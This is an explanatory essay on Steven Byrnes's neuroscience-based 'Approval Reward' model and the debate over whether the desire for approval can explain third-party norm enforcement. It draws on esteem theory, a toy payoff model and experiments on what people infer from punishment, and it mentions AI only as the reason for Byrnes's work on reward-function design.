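# Approval Reward and the origin of norm enforcement

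## Approval Reward and the other social motives in Byrnes's model

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group approve of, and they disapprove when someone breaks it. Norms can concern serious matters, such as honesty, or minor ones, such as the cut of a pair of jeans. Norm enforcement, as distinct from following a norm oneself, is criticising, shunning or punishing someone else for breaking it. The enforcer is often the person harmed, as when a shopper protests at losing her place in a queue. But shoppers further forward, who have lost nothing, sometimes scold the queue-jumper too. Punishment by someone the violation did not harm is called third-party punishment. It needs more explanation than ordinary retaliation because the punisher makes an effort and risks a quarrel for no obvious gain.

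In November 2025 Steven Byrnes, a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, argued that one innate motive explains much of this behaviour. He calls it Approval Reward, the pleasure a person feels when friends or admired people seem to feel good about them, and the displeasure when those people seem to feel bad about them. On his account people follow norms to win that approval, and enforcing norms is an extension of the same habit. A commenter writing as ScienceBall replied that approval could sustain punishment in a group but could not start it, and Byrnes then added anger to his explanation. In his model, Approval Reward is one of four rewards that he traces to a hypothetical circuit in the brain.

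Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, built the model for an engineering purpose. He thinks someone may build an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad competence of a human mind, that learns on the same principles as the brain. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that scores events as good or bad and so shapes what the machine wants. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) asks what reward function would make such a machine care about human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes care about one another in that way, so Byrnes looked for the rewards responsible. However, he suggests leaving out the rewards that concern enemies in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), and in a comment under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025)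 he admits to "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in a machine.

### Rewards, drives and desires

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses "reward" for a signal inside the brain, never for an object in the world such as cheese. A hungry mouse that eats cheese will probably have several reward signals along the way. The signal can also be negative, as with pain.

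An innate drive, in his usage, is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that sends such signals. Genes specify these circuits, and he guesses that humans have dozens of them. A desire, by contrast, is learned. When a reward arrives, the brain credits whatever concept was active just before, and that concept comes to seem good in itself. A person can come to desire world peace or a nap in this way, though genes don't specify either desire.

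Byrnes adds that a desire persists only while it keeps predicting reward. Someone who looks forward to an activity and then finds it miserable and embarrassing may try it once more, but probably not ten more times. This learning continues through adult life. Any explanation of norm enforcement has to account for it, because a person who started scolding others purely because it won admiration should lose the desire to do it once the admiration stopped.

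Byrnes imagines listing every thought and situation that triggers a particular innate circuit over someone's life, and he expects the list to fall into loose clusters. He uses "Approval Reward" to name the reward signals that belong to one of those clusters, rather than a drive or a desire.

### The compassion / spite circuit

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala and learns during life, and a "Steering Subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose wiring is genetic. The idea that evolution gave the brain specialised teaching signals also appears in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which recounts a 2016 proposal that many specific cost functions train different parts of the cortex. Social rewards, unlike hunger, raise the problem of how to connect the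 two subsystems. Suppose a man hears from Jun that Xiu thinks he is cute. His cortex represents this fact in a pattern of activity unique to his brain, which his genes could not have specified in advance, yet his hypothalamus must somehow respond to it with pleasure. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes's solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem for things such as faces, voices and gait. He infers that they exist from the fact that nearly all animals behave differently towards members of their own species. Any of these detectors can switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). A predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany the flag and can eventually switch it on without the detectors, so just thinking of an absent friend can engage social instincts.

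When the flag is up, the brain needs to estimate what the other person feels, but it has only ever had direct access to its own feelings. Normally, a person's concepts of feelings track her bodily sensations, so her concept of stress is active when she is stressed. Byrnes proposes that the flag cuts off attention to those sensations for a fraction of a second. Her concepts of feelings can then match the rest of her current thought, which is about someone else. If her boss Zoe looks pleased, the concept of pleasure becomes active. A predictor that learned to link this concept with her own pleasure now fires in response to Zoe's. Because the flag is up, the Steering Subsystem can register the signal as another person's pleasure. The predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body. If it also learned during these episodes, it would presumably stop responding to Zoe's pleasure, because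 Zoe's pleasure does not predict her own.

This requires only a learned association between Zoe's face and a feeling, not taking her point of view in a rich sense. Byrnes also infers from the mechanism that social instincts can react directly only to what people seem to feel. The hypothalamus has built-in signals for states like arousal and pain but none for saxophones, so it can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at one. By the same reasoning, it has no signal for a broken rule, so a breach of a norm could affect this circuit only through somebody's feelings, such as a victim's distress or a friend's disgust.

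The reward a person gets from someone else's feelings also depends on a friend-or-enemy setting. When the setting is positive, the other person's pleasure produces positive reward and their displeasure negative reward, which Byrnes identifies with compassion. When it is negative, these rewards reverse, producing spite. At an extreme negative value, the impulse is to attack at once. He pictures two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one for friend and one for enemy, similar to the cells that govern hunger and fullness.

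The strength of the response depends on bodily arousal, by which Byrnes means the brief jolt, visible as widening pupils, that comes with noticing or thinking of someone who matters. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but the boss's mood has a stronger effect because more depends on dealing with her. Byrnes used to believe that people want approval from others in proportion to how much they admire them. He now thinks that how much they want it depends on the stakes of the interaction. His nine-year-old son, for example, strives endlessly to impress his parents but hardly cared about the adoration of a visiting four-year-old. Byrnes's usual phrase for the people whose feelings count, "friends and idols", is shorthand for a positive setting combined with high arousal.

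He writes no equation, but his description comes to roughly this:

reward ≈ (the other person's apparent pleasure) × (friend-or-enemy setting) × (arousal)

An enemy in distress contributes two negative numbers, whose product is positive, and so the sight is enjoyable.

### What turns a friend into an enemy

Byrnes's later reply to ScienceBall relies mostly on the friend-or-enemy setting, which is among the vaguest parts of the model. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he suggests that the setting moves towards "friend" when thoughts of a person coincide with something good, for instance when that person gives food to someone hungry, and perhaps towards "enemy" when they coincide with something bad. He expects many other circuits to contribute. Learned predictors would let the setting carry over from one person to another, so a stranger who resembles past benefactors would start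 closer to "friend". In *Social drives 1*, he describes himself as "a bit hazy on the details" of how the brain calculates and updates the setting.

In a discussion of envy, Byrnes imagines a child who loves juice but has none, watching Sally drink hers. The child's frustration is not social in origin, since he would feel the same way during a juice shortage on seeing his usual sandwich and brown paper bag without any juice. But Sally is now the source of something unpleasant, which pushes him towards seeing her as an enemy and looking for an excuse to blame her. Elsewhere Byrnes argues that people learn from childhood to sort others by how strongly those others respond to suffering. If Alice deals with Bob in a relaxed, businesslike way and leaves while he is still in trouble, people who care about Bob may class her as an enemy and so condemn her, although she neither caused his trouble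 nor made it worse.

Byrnes also thinks the setting can change within a second or two as attention moves. On this view, someone who calls Genghis Khan's killings a catastrophe and then concedes that he was a talented leader would switch from "enemy" to "friend" mid-sentence, and would never be in both states at once. Attention is partly voluntary, so people have some choice over whom they treat as an enemy, and they tend to choose whichever view feels better. The idea has some intuitive appeal, but it makes the setting hard to infer from behaviour, since almost any mixture of warmth and hostility could be explained as rapid switching.

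Some evidence from mice shows that an animal's feelings about a known individual can change. *From friend to foe* (Mesa, 2026) describes a pathway from the hippocampus to the amygdala that changes the emotional value attached to a familiar mouse, while the hippocampus's record of that mouse's identity stays stable. These are not the cells Byrnes postulates, which he would look for in the hypothalamus. A change in feeling towards a bully also falls short of a switch that makes the bully's suffering pleasant.

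### The four rewards

Byrnes distinguishes four rewards by whether the circuit is responding to a friend or an enemy, and by whether that friend or enemy is thinking about the person receiving the reward at the time.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | **Sympathy Reward.** A friend's fever breaks, and the news comes as a relief. | **Approval Reward.** An admired teacher praises an essay, and its author glows. |
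| **Enemy** | **Schadenfreude Reward.** A detested rival loses a contest, and his dejection is a pleasure to watch. | **Provocation Reward.** A boy taunts a classmate he hates and enjoys making him furious. |

Sympathy Reward can lead people to ignore suffering as well as relieve it. Thinking about a friend's suffering is unpleasant, and a person can end the unpleasantness by helping, by looking away, or by coming to see the friend as unimportant or hostile. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they sometimes look away. He explains this partly by Approval Reward, because people enjoy imagining being admired for their compassion. He also uses Approval Reward to explain why people who relieve someone's suffering often feel better than they did before they learned of it, when sympathy alone should only return them to normal.

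The most distinctive claim in Byrnes's model is that the same circuit produces both rewards in the friend row. Byrnes thinks the wish to be admired needs no extra machinery to establish that Zoe's pleasure is about me, because ordinary social life makes the connection. Zoe's gaze strongly triggers the detectors in my brainstem, and when she looks at me, she is almost inevitably thinking about me. The same holds when she turns to face me or walks up and says hello. The circuit therefore fires hardest when the feeling it registers is about me, and from those rewards I develop a desire for Zoe to think well of me. When the circuit responds to people who are occupied with something else, I learn a general concern for their happiness instead.

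If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, compassionate people should also crave admiration, but Byrnes observes that the two vary somewhat independently. He replies that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts reliably to eye contact will learn to want admiration more than to feel compassion. He conjectures that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, since they respond readily to people at the edge of their attention and may avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them. This reply is coherent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a shared circuit is now compatible with a weak correlation between the two motives as well as a strong one. Byrnes makes one prediction from this, that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion,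 but he has not checked it and does not hold it firmly.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes calls the word "unified" a bit of an exaggeration for the whole table. He now suspects that different groups of cells handle the friend and enemy rows, with similar mechanisms, but he still holds that the two columns share a circuit.

### Approval that nobody has expressed

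People obey norms when they are alone, so a theory built on approval has to explain how approval can work without an audience. Byrnes argues that the brain can generate reward from a thought, and he uses fear of spiders to explain why. Genes can specify a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not for a spider that someone merely has reason to believe is behind the sofa. If only visible spiders produced negative reward, people would learn to avoid it by closing their eyes. Byrnes argues that the brain avoids this because learned predictors generalise before the reward signal as well as after it. The belief that a spider is near resembles the sight of one closely enough to trigger negative reward, and because that signal is real, the brain does not unlearn the fear.

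Approval works the same way in his account. If an important person makes a confusing remark and the listener realises an hour later that it was a compliment, the reward comes at the moment of realising. The reward can also come without any remark. Bob, whose friends love wine, can imagine how they would feel if they heard him discussing a vintage, and find the thought pleasant. If he has such thoughts often enough, they contribute to pride and to his image of himself as a connoisseur. Byrnes notes that the imagined admirer can even be a cartoon character. When a reader asked about guilt over deeds that nobody will ever discover, he answered that a person may be consciously certain that nobody will find out and still have some of the visceral reaction that goes with a chance of exposure.

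Byrnes has not settled how long imagined approval can last without real approval. In his 2026 notes, he argues both sides. The pessimistic argument is that people behave badly or erratically in isolation or when they hold unchecked power, which suggests that the habit needs occasional reinforcement from actual praise and blame. The optimistic reply is that this need may not be absolute. Imagining approval also requires some knowledge of other people; Bob can picture his friends' pleasure because he already knows that they like wine.

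### How far Byrnes trusts the model

Byrnes says in the 2024 article that his confidence falls as the argument proceeds. He regards the division between learned and innate parts of the brain, the brainstem detectors, and the learned predictors as "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the shifts of attention that would let the brain register another person's feelings. The compassion / spite circuit, which the debate about norms depends on, is among the later proposals, which he calls much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

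Nobody has identified the friend-or-enemy neurons, though Byrnes guesses that they are in the medial hypothalamus. He has a slightly more specific guess for the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, the medial preoptic area, because many cell groups there take part in social behaviour. The third version of the preprint, which he posted in May 2026, still has "a sketch" in its title. The animal evidence he cites is also modest. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they are on friendly terms with it. But he concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain both results, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate.

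One reader of *Social drives 1* complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding mechanisms to the model as he answered questions, and proposed experiments. For example, if admiration and condemnation of the same person really alternate, electrodes on the cheek and brow should show the corresponding muscles activating in alternation. Byrnes granted that after-the-fact storytelling was a danger and described much of his previous answer as low-confidence brainstorming. But he doubted that such experiments were worth running because he could imagine explaining either result, an admission that weakens his theory. He has more hope for anatomy. To look for the flag, he suggests finding the brainstem cells that detect faces, tracing where their outputs go, and studying each destination in turn.

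## The case that wanting approval is enough

Byrnes's original argument about norm enforcement takes up one short paragraph at the end of a longer account of norm-following. How people try to win approval depends on who their friends and idols are. They might be honest or ruthless, keep clean or look dishevelled, do rigorous analytic philosophy or skateboard well.

Byrnes finds "norm-following" a slightly inaccurate name, because people want approval and conforming is only one way to get it. The first person to wear a new style isn't following a norm, but she still hopes her friends will like it. People are also selective about whose norms they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds tend to think 17-year-olds are awesome and 40-year-olds are embarrassing, so they copy the older teenagers and ignore the 40-year-olds' norms or make a show of breaking them. If children absorbed whatever norms they encountered,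 parents and teachers would probably have far more influence on how they dress.

He extends the point to self-described rebels. He thinks they almost certainly take their norms from somewhere else, perhaps from film characters or a social circle that admires authenticity. This is less convincing than the case of the teenagers, because a theorist could explain any behaviour by imagining an admired audience for it.

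### Punishing as a way to show what one values

Wanting approval can lead people to enforce norms as well as follow them, because both affect what others associate with them. Suppose a student admires a teacher who prizes honesty. If the teacher sees him own up to a mistake or criticise a classmate for cheating, she connects him with honesty, and he enjoys her good opinion. Because the same reward makes both acts attractive to him, Byrnes's explanation doesn't need a separate instinct to punish.

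This makes third-party punishment look less odd. The cheating did the student no harm, but it gave him a chance to display honesty by visibly responding to it. Honesty is otherwise hard to display, because people usually don't notice when someone doesn't cheat.

Byrnes gives the example of a man whose friends and idols like baggy jeans. When the man mocks a stranger in skinny jeans for dressing like a dork, he feels a bit of pride. According to Byrnes, he is subtly imagining how his friends would react if they could see him standing up for a style they like and against one they dislike. The imagined reaction is much weaker than real approval, but it is immediate and takes only a brief shift of attention. Later he will probably tell his friends the story and enjoy their actual approval as well.

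The stranger has hurt nobody, and none of the man's friends are present. If only real praise motivated him, it would be hard to explain why he goes to the trouble now for a reward that may come next week or never. Imagined approval rewards him immediately. Byrnes thinks that many people get these small rewards constantly, and he wouldn't be surprised if one person had 10,000 such moments in a day, though this is a guess.

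Most people who scold a liar would deny that they wanted approval. Byrnes can accept that they are sincere, because he thinks people often don't notice when they are imagining an audience. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he only recently realised that he was picturing that person enjoying each paragraph. He also thinks the motive need not involve a plan, because the other person's pleasure is rewarding in itself and any gain in standing is a side effect. Some theorists hold instead that people please others to raise their own standing later, but Byrnes calls this a minor dispute because both views predict more or less the same behaviour.

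Byrnes extends this reply with an account of self-image. He proposes that thinking about oneself usually involves picturing oneself from the outside. A desire that a person's friends admire therefore feels good whenever they think of themselves as having it, so they come to endorse it and try to act on it. In a culture that admires solitary walks and looks down on reading, a woman who likes both will probably regard the wish to walk as truly her own and the wish to read as a bad habit. In a culture with the opposite tastes, she would see them the other way round. Someone who has come to value honesty in this way will believe that she criticises liars because lying is wrong. This explanation fits ordinary experience, but it also means that asking people why they punish can't settle whether Byrnes is right.

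### Disapproval that costs nothing

Philosophers, economists and lawyers used the desire for esteem to explain norms long before Byrnes did, but they started from the problem that following and enforcing norms takes effort. Everyone on a street may prefer it clean, but each resident may find it easier to drop litter and leave the cleaning to others. A norm against littering would help, but somebody has to watch the neighbours and tell them off, which is also a chore. A generation of social theorists concluded that people who won't pick up litter for the common good won't enforce a norm against it either.

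The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit reject this conclusion, and in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000) they call the difficulty a "pseudo-problem". They assume that people care what others think of them even if the others say and do nothing. They also assume that people can often tell when someone has seen them and what that person thinks, or at least that they risk being judged. Finally, they assume that people can improve the opinion they expect by acting differently. On these assumptions, a resident who drops a wrapper in front of a neighbour suffers immediately from the neighbour's lower opinion, although the neighbour has only looked out of her window. Pettit had already made the argument in 1990, and he and Brennan published a book on esteem in 2004.

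Besides arguing that disapproval is easy, Brennan and Pettit argue that nobody can simply decide to think well or badly of someone. An opinion of another person is an involuntary response to how that person appears, so an observer who offered to sell her esteem would have nothing genuine to sell. Disapproving of a litterer takes her no effort, so she saves none by leaving it to others, and we don't need a motive to explain why she does it.

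The legal scholar Richard McAdams, in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (1997), used the same idea to explain where norms come from. He proposes that norms begin with each person's desire for esteem relative to others, and that withholding esteem can, "under certain conditions", penalize someone at no loss to the person withholding it. He accepts that this penalty is often extremely small. He argues that so weak a desire can support a powerful norm because of how people respond to one another, with some struggling to avoid looking deviant and others competing to be heroic.

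Esteem depends partly on how a person compares with everyone else, as two examples from Brennan and Pettit show. Someone who clears the rubbish outside his fence will almost certainly win admiration if other householders don't usually do it. A dog owner who doesn't clean up after his dog will attract much more disapproval when most owners do than he would if his carelessness were typical. A norm could therefore grow without anyone having to scold anyone else. The first few people to clean up would earn admiration, and others would join them. Cleaning up would then earn less praise, but failing to do it would become more embarrassing, until even people with no interest in being admired did it to avoid standing out.

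People still have to know what others think. McAdams and the economist Eric Rasmusen return to this point in their survey *Norms in Law and Economics* (2003), explaining that good conduct earns esteem only if others know about it and the person knows that they know. Someone who misbehaves in secret escapes disapproval, and someone who fools others can enjoy esteem he hasn't earned. A norm could therefore arise from the desire for esteem where members of a group largely agree about what deserves it, run some risk of others finding out what they do, and are aware of both facts. If half the street admired tidy pavements and the other half thought them fussy, a resident would have no clear reason to sweep.

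Since disapproval can work without anyone expressing it, people can also be wrong about it, as McAdams and Rasmusen point out. In Byrnes's model, people assume by default that others feel what they themselves would feel in the same situation, which may be one reason for these mistakes. He describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game and beams afterwards, even though the adult has plainly said that he doesn't care. The same habit could lead people to expect disapproval that nobody feels. A group might even keep up a norm that none of its members want, because each fears the others' disapproval.

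Byrnes can also use imagined approval to explain behaviour that the esteem theories attribute to other motives. McAdams and Rasmusen think esteem can't restrain a person who is sure that nobody knows what she has done, so they treat guilt as a separate incentive. Byrnes thinks the imagined reactions of friends can influence her even then. How strongly such private rewards motivate people is uncertain. *Self-esteem and social esteem* disputes Adam Smith's claim that people care most about their own approval, because its implications for the effects of social esteem don't fit the facts. If a real audience matters that much, the motivation of the man who mocks skinny jeans may depend more on telling his friends the story than Byrnes's example suggests.

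Wanting esteem can also make it harder to win. According to the social theorist Jon Elster, "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". Brennan and Pettit reply that this doesn't apply to skills, since a pianist who is showing off still proves that she can play. It applies better to virtues, because honesty in front of an audience is poor evidence of honesty in private. This is a difficulty for Byrnes's theory, in which punishing a liar is attractive because it makes the punisher look honest. The difficulty is smaller for a man who mocks unfashionable jeans, since his friends can believe that he shares their taste even if he is obviously trying to please them.

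Brennan and Pettit answer that most people don't despise a modest concern for others' opinions, and would find someone with no such concern shameless. They add that people can pursue esteem without thinking about it. A public servant may work hard out of habit and reconsider only if people stop appreciating the work. In the same way, a woman who regularly criticises liars may do so without thinking about admiration, though the habit should fade if the admiration stops, as in Byrnes's model.

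### Approval as an early form of teaching

Esteem theories generally take the desire for esteem as given. A 2023 paper in *Biology and Philosophy* instead proposes how people could come to value approval, and argues that approval was spreading norms early in human history, before complex language. It treats approval and disapproval as reinforcement and punishment in the psychologist's sense, events that make the behaviour they follow more or less likely to happen again. Grunts or cries would have been enough to express them. The paper uses "norm" to mean little more than a regular pattern of behaviour, without the shared attitudes that esteem theorists have in mind.

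One argument for the account is that approval makes learning safer and easier. Finding out by experience that a mushroom is poisonous can kill a child, whereas a scolding only upsets her. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil or his technique, but an experienced neighbour can show displeasure at his technique while he is still planting. The other argument is that approval was valuable in itself to people who moved around and could carry few possessions, because their reputation might have been the most important thing they had.

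Both arguments seem to assume what they are meant to explain. A good reputation is useful in a community that already has norms, and a neighbour's frown is informative only if he isn't trying to mislead. The proposed answer draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that human ancestors were cooperating as early as 1.8 million years ago. In a collective hunt, everyone is present when the meat is divided and can see who takes too much. Weapons also make it harder for one strong individual to dominate the rest. A rule against taking more than a fair share could emerge under these conditions without earlier norms, and parents would have good reason to teach it to their children.

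Castro, Toro and colleagues had already argued that approval and disapproval transmit culture through reinforcement. The main difference is that Castro and Toro appear to think a specialised adaptation makes approval rewarding, while the 2023 account proposes that children could learn to find it rewarding with the same general abilities they use to learn about fire and chocolate. A pleased parent tends to bring food, warmth and gentle touch, and an angry one tends to make loud noises. A baby who learns this connection comes to treat the parent's pleasure as good in itself. Byrnes is closer to Castro and Toro because he traces the reward to an innate circuit, although that circuit needs learning to recognise what other people feel.

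The 2023 proposal shows how ordinary learning could make people care about approval, which is weaker than showing that it did. Its examples are more useful for explaining enforcement than its view about what is innate. The parent who scolds a child over a mushroom wants the child to live. The hunters who exclude or attack a greedy companion resent losing their share of the meat. In these cases, approval and disapproval explain why the people who receive them change their behaviour, but those who express them have motives other than wanting approval. As an exception, the proposal suggests that members of a community might disapprove of parents who fail to correct their children, which would give those parents a reason to scold that does come from wanting approval.

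### From a bad opinion to an open rebuke

The esteem theorists explain well how people could start following norms. A resident who only suspects that the neighbours dislike litter already has a reason to use the bin. But a shopper who scolds a queue-jumper on someone else's behalf has to speak up as well as think badly of him, and he may answer back.

The argument that disapproval takes no effort doesn't cover gossip, ostracism or open rebukes, because these are voluntary. Brennan and Pettit hold that people can't choose their opinions of others, but can choose whether to pay attention to someone, tell others what they think, or be seen in that person's company. Anyone who can choose to speak can also stay quiet and hope that somebody else will speak, so the free-rider problem returns.

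Research on norms has long recognised that sanctions differ in this way. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, list guilt and shame separately from sanctions that burden the person imposing them. McAdams and Rasmusen's examples range from gossip and insults, through shunning and boycotts, to destroying property and violence. They ask why third parties ever accept the burden of punishing, and answer that doing so can be part of a self-interested convention. Where the group has a norm in their stricter sense, either the people who follow it or the people who reward and punish them must have some non-material motive. This leaves open what motivates the punisher in any particular case.

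The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a similar point against the political theorist Russell Hardin, who had tried to explain cooperation within organisations by self-interest and conventions. In *Beyond Homo Economicus*, Anderson (2000) objects that he never shows how the system of incentives could get started unless some people, such as voters, imposed sanctions for reasons other than self-interest. The esteem theory, which was not her target, can explain the first silent disapproval without anyone acting. But her objection does apply once the theory has to explain people who speak up even when doing so leaves them worse off.

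A defender of approval can reply that onlookers reward the punisher. If the other shoppers think well of a woman who confronts a queue-jumper, their good opinion may matter more to her than the risk of an argument. Nobody has to reward the shoppers for approving of her, because approval takes no effort and they can't help what they think. Byrnes argues that they approve because her rebuke shows that she cares about something they care about too. Combining his argument with the older theories gives the best case for approval as a sufficient motive, because it can explain why people punish at some risk to themselves without requiring a further reward for the onlookers.

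The desire for approval could motivate riskier punishment when the approval is more rewarding. The man who mocks a stranger's jeans risks little, so a faint imagined reward might be enough for him. Confronting someone who may turn violent would take a much larger reward, such as the admiration of people who matter greatly to the punisher. If approval is the only motive, people should intervene less often as the danger rises, unless they can also expect more admiration.

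Wanting approval can also discourage enforcement. Byrnes admits that he feels an unusually strong urge to please the few famous people he has met. He uses the idea that important people's approval carries extra weight to explain why the powerful end up surrounded by flunkies. Powerful people choose companions who flatter them, and even independent-minded subordinates become more eager to please. A subordinate who wants her boss's approval has a reason to keep quiet about his misconduct, unless other people she admires would think better of her for speaking out.

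Silent disapproval has the least effect on people who don't care about those who disapprove of them. In Byrnes's model, someone can shut out disapproval much as he can shut out a friend's suffering, or he can find new friends who like what he does. Disapproval from 40-year-olds won't change a 13-year-old who enjoys annoying them. To influence someone like this, a group may have to take away something he values, which requires a member willing to act. She might do it in the hope of being admired, but only if she already expects the others to see the punishment as a sign of what she values.

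## The objection that no one would punish first

ScienceBall questioned that expectation in a comment on Byrnes's argument. ScienceBall accepts that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms, but doubts Byrnes's further claim that punishing dishonest people wins approval for the same reason.

The two acts look different to an onlooker. A teacher who watches a student own up to a mistake sees him being honest. When she watches him berate a classmate for cheating, she sees an angry boy and an upset cheat. She will connect the angry boy with honesty only if she takes his anger as opposition to the cheating. Association alone wouldn't be enough, because it could just as easily link him with cheating or with shouting at people.

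### The argument in steps

ScienceBall wrote the objection in ordinary prose, but it breaks down into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Approval for doing X does not by itself imply approval for punishing someone who fails to do X.
2. A person who punishes to win approval must therefore expect onlookers to take the punishment as a sign that she values X.
3. She can expect this only if she already knows that people punish what they dislike, and she can learn that only from examples of punishment.
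4. If approval is the only motive for punishing, nobody punishes without that expectation.

According to the objection, nobody who wants only approval will be the first to punish in a group that has never seen punishment, so some other motive must have led to the first punishment.

This objection is compatible with much of Byrnes's account. ScienceBall grants that once enforcement exists, approval can "keep it going" for a while. The objection would hold even if everyone who scolds a liar today does it purely for approval. Similarly, a shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects other people to accept it from her. This explains why notes circulate, but not why anyone accepted the first one. Early notes were often promises of gold or silver, so people had a separate reason to want them.

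ScienceBall suggests that the separate reason for punishment might be something like sympathy for victims when a violation does harm, but ends the comment with "I'm not sure about this, though." The caution is sensible, because premise 3 is a claim about what people can and can't work out for themselves, and the comment offers no evidence for it.

### A toy model with four friends

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that premise. A woman is deciding whether to scold a liar in front of four friends who all value honesty. Each friend who sees the scolding as support for honesty gives her approval worth 3, and each who sees it as mere aggression gives her disapproval worth −2. The effort and risk of scolding subtract 1 from her total.

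Let p be the probability she assigns to any one friend reading it as support. From that friend she expects 3p − 2(1 − p), which is 5p − 2. Four friends give four times as much, and after subtracting the cost her expected payoff is

20p − 9

Scolding the liar is therefore worthwhile for her only if p is above 0.45. A larger audience lowers this threshold a little, but never below 0.4, because at 0.4 the benefit she can expect from each friend equals the expected harm. With a single friend watching, p must be above 0.6.

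Suppose she learns by the rule p = (1 + k)/(5 + k), where k is the number of times she has seen somebody punish a violation and turn out to value the norm. This is a common way of updating a guess. She starts as if she remembered five cases, one of which confirmed the link, and adds each new case to the tally.

| Confirming cases seen (k) | Probability of a favourable reading (p) | Expected payoff |
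|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | +1 |

After three cases she will punish, and others can learn from her example. But if everyone starts at the top of the table, everyone expects to lose 5, so no one punishes and k stays at zero indefinitely.

A few acts of punishment could be enough to start the process. Anyone who gained more than 5 from punishing for some unrelated reason would punish anyway, and after three such acts, if people understood them, approval would be enough to motivate further punishment. The number depends on how firmly people doubt the link at the start. If the woman began with the same estimate of 0.2 but held it as though it rested on 50 cases instead of five, she would need to see 23 confirming cases.

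If she instead starts at p = 0.5, without having seen any punishment, her expected payoff is +1 and she scolds the first liar she meets. Her friends, their values and what she loses by scolding are all unchanged. The objection therefore rests on a numerical version of premise 3, that someone who has never seen punishment would give onlookers less than a 45 per cent chance of understanding it.

### Whether onlookers could work it out

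People are good at guessing what others want by watching what they do. Someone who sees a man cross the road whenever a dog approaches will conclude that he dislikes dogs, even if she has never seen anyone avoid a dog before. She could reason the same way about a scolding. If a woman is calm until a man lies, and then scolds only him, the lie probably bothered her.

Psychologists model this kind of reasoning as inverse planning. An observer has a rough idea of how people choose actions to get what they want, and works backwards from the action to the wants behind it. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) applied the idea to punishment. They described imaginary societies in which, for example, an authority catches someone "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of his "jats". Participants rated how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority,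 both before and after learning how the authority responded.

In the first experiment, 358 participants judged an act to be more wrong if the authority punished it than if the authority let it go. Punishment raised their ratings of wrongness by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale when they had read that the authority cared about justice, but by only about 0.7 when they had read that the authority didn't particularly care about it.

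None of these people had seen anyone dax or lose his jats, but they still drew conclusions about daxing. That counts against a strict version of premise 3, in which observers would need examples for each new norm. However, they were American adults with a lifetime's experience of punishment, whereas ScienceBall's argument is about people with no experience of it.

Observers in the formal model behind the experiment also start with much of what such people would lack. They assume that an authority weighs its own gains and losses, the harm to the target (which a biased authority may want or wish to avoid), and whether the punishment is in proportion to the wrong. Only proportion connects the punishment to the wrongness of the act. An observer who had never thought of people punishing in proportion to wrongs would have to attribute the punishment to self-interest or hostility, which is the reading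 that loses the woman in the toy model 2 points per friend. By contrast, an earlier paper, *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), reports a pilot with 30 people in which participants who knew nothing about an authority already leaned towards thinking it cared about justice. We can't tell from the pilot whether they had learned this from seeing punishment.

An onlooker who only wants to know whether somebody dislikes lying may not need the idea of proportion. But a single outburst has many possible explanations, including an old grudge or a bad mood, and a careful punisher could rule some of them out by choosing her target. In a further experiment with 535 people, Radkani and colleagues found that observers learned more from punishment about the wrongness of an act when the authority was an ally of the person punished than when it was a competitor. The effect was modest,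 and it narrowly missed statistical significance among participants who already believed the authority was just. The result suggests that the first person to punish a lie would show her dislike of lying more clearly by scolding a friend than a rival, although she would risk the friendship.

Observers can also accept both of the toy model's readings at once. On average across the conditions of the first experiment, they saw authorities who punished as both more concerned with justice and more biased against the target than authorities who did nothing. A friend might admire the woman's commitment to honesty and still become a little wary of her.

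For approval to motivate her, the woman must also predict what her friends will conclude, which is probably the easier part. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, hold that people deciding whether to punish consider what observers will infer about their values. In Byrnes's model, people assume by default that others react as they would. So if she would take a stranger's scolding as a sign that the stranger cares about honesty, she will expect her friends to interpret her scolding the same way.

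So premise 3 is too strong as ScienceBall put it. People with ordinary skill at reading one another could get some way towards the right interpretation without examples, and in the toy model they would not have to get far. But onlookers can treat an attack as evidence of dislike only because people do sometimes attack what they dislike. If people only ever attacked others for applause, a scolding would be evidence of wanting applause. The inference therefore relies on a motive besides approval, though that motive needn't involve norms. It would be enough that people lash out at whoever gets in their way, which is roughly how Byrnes replied.

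### Chance, speech and thanks

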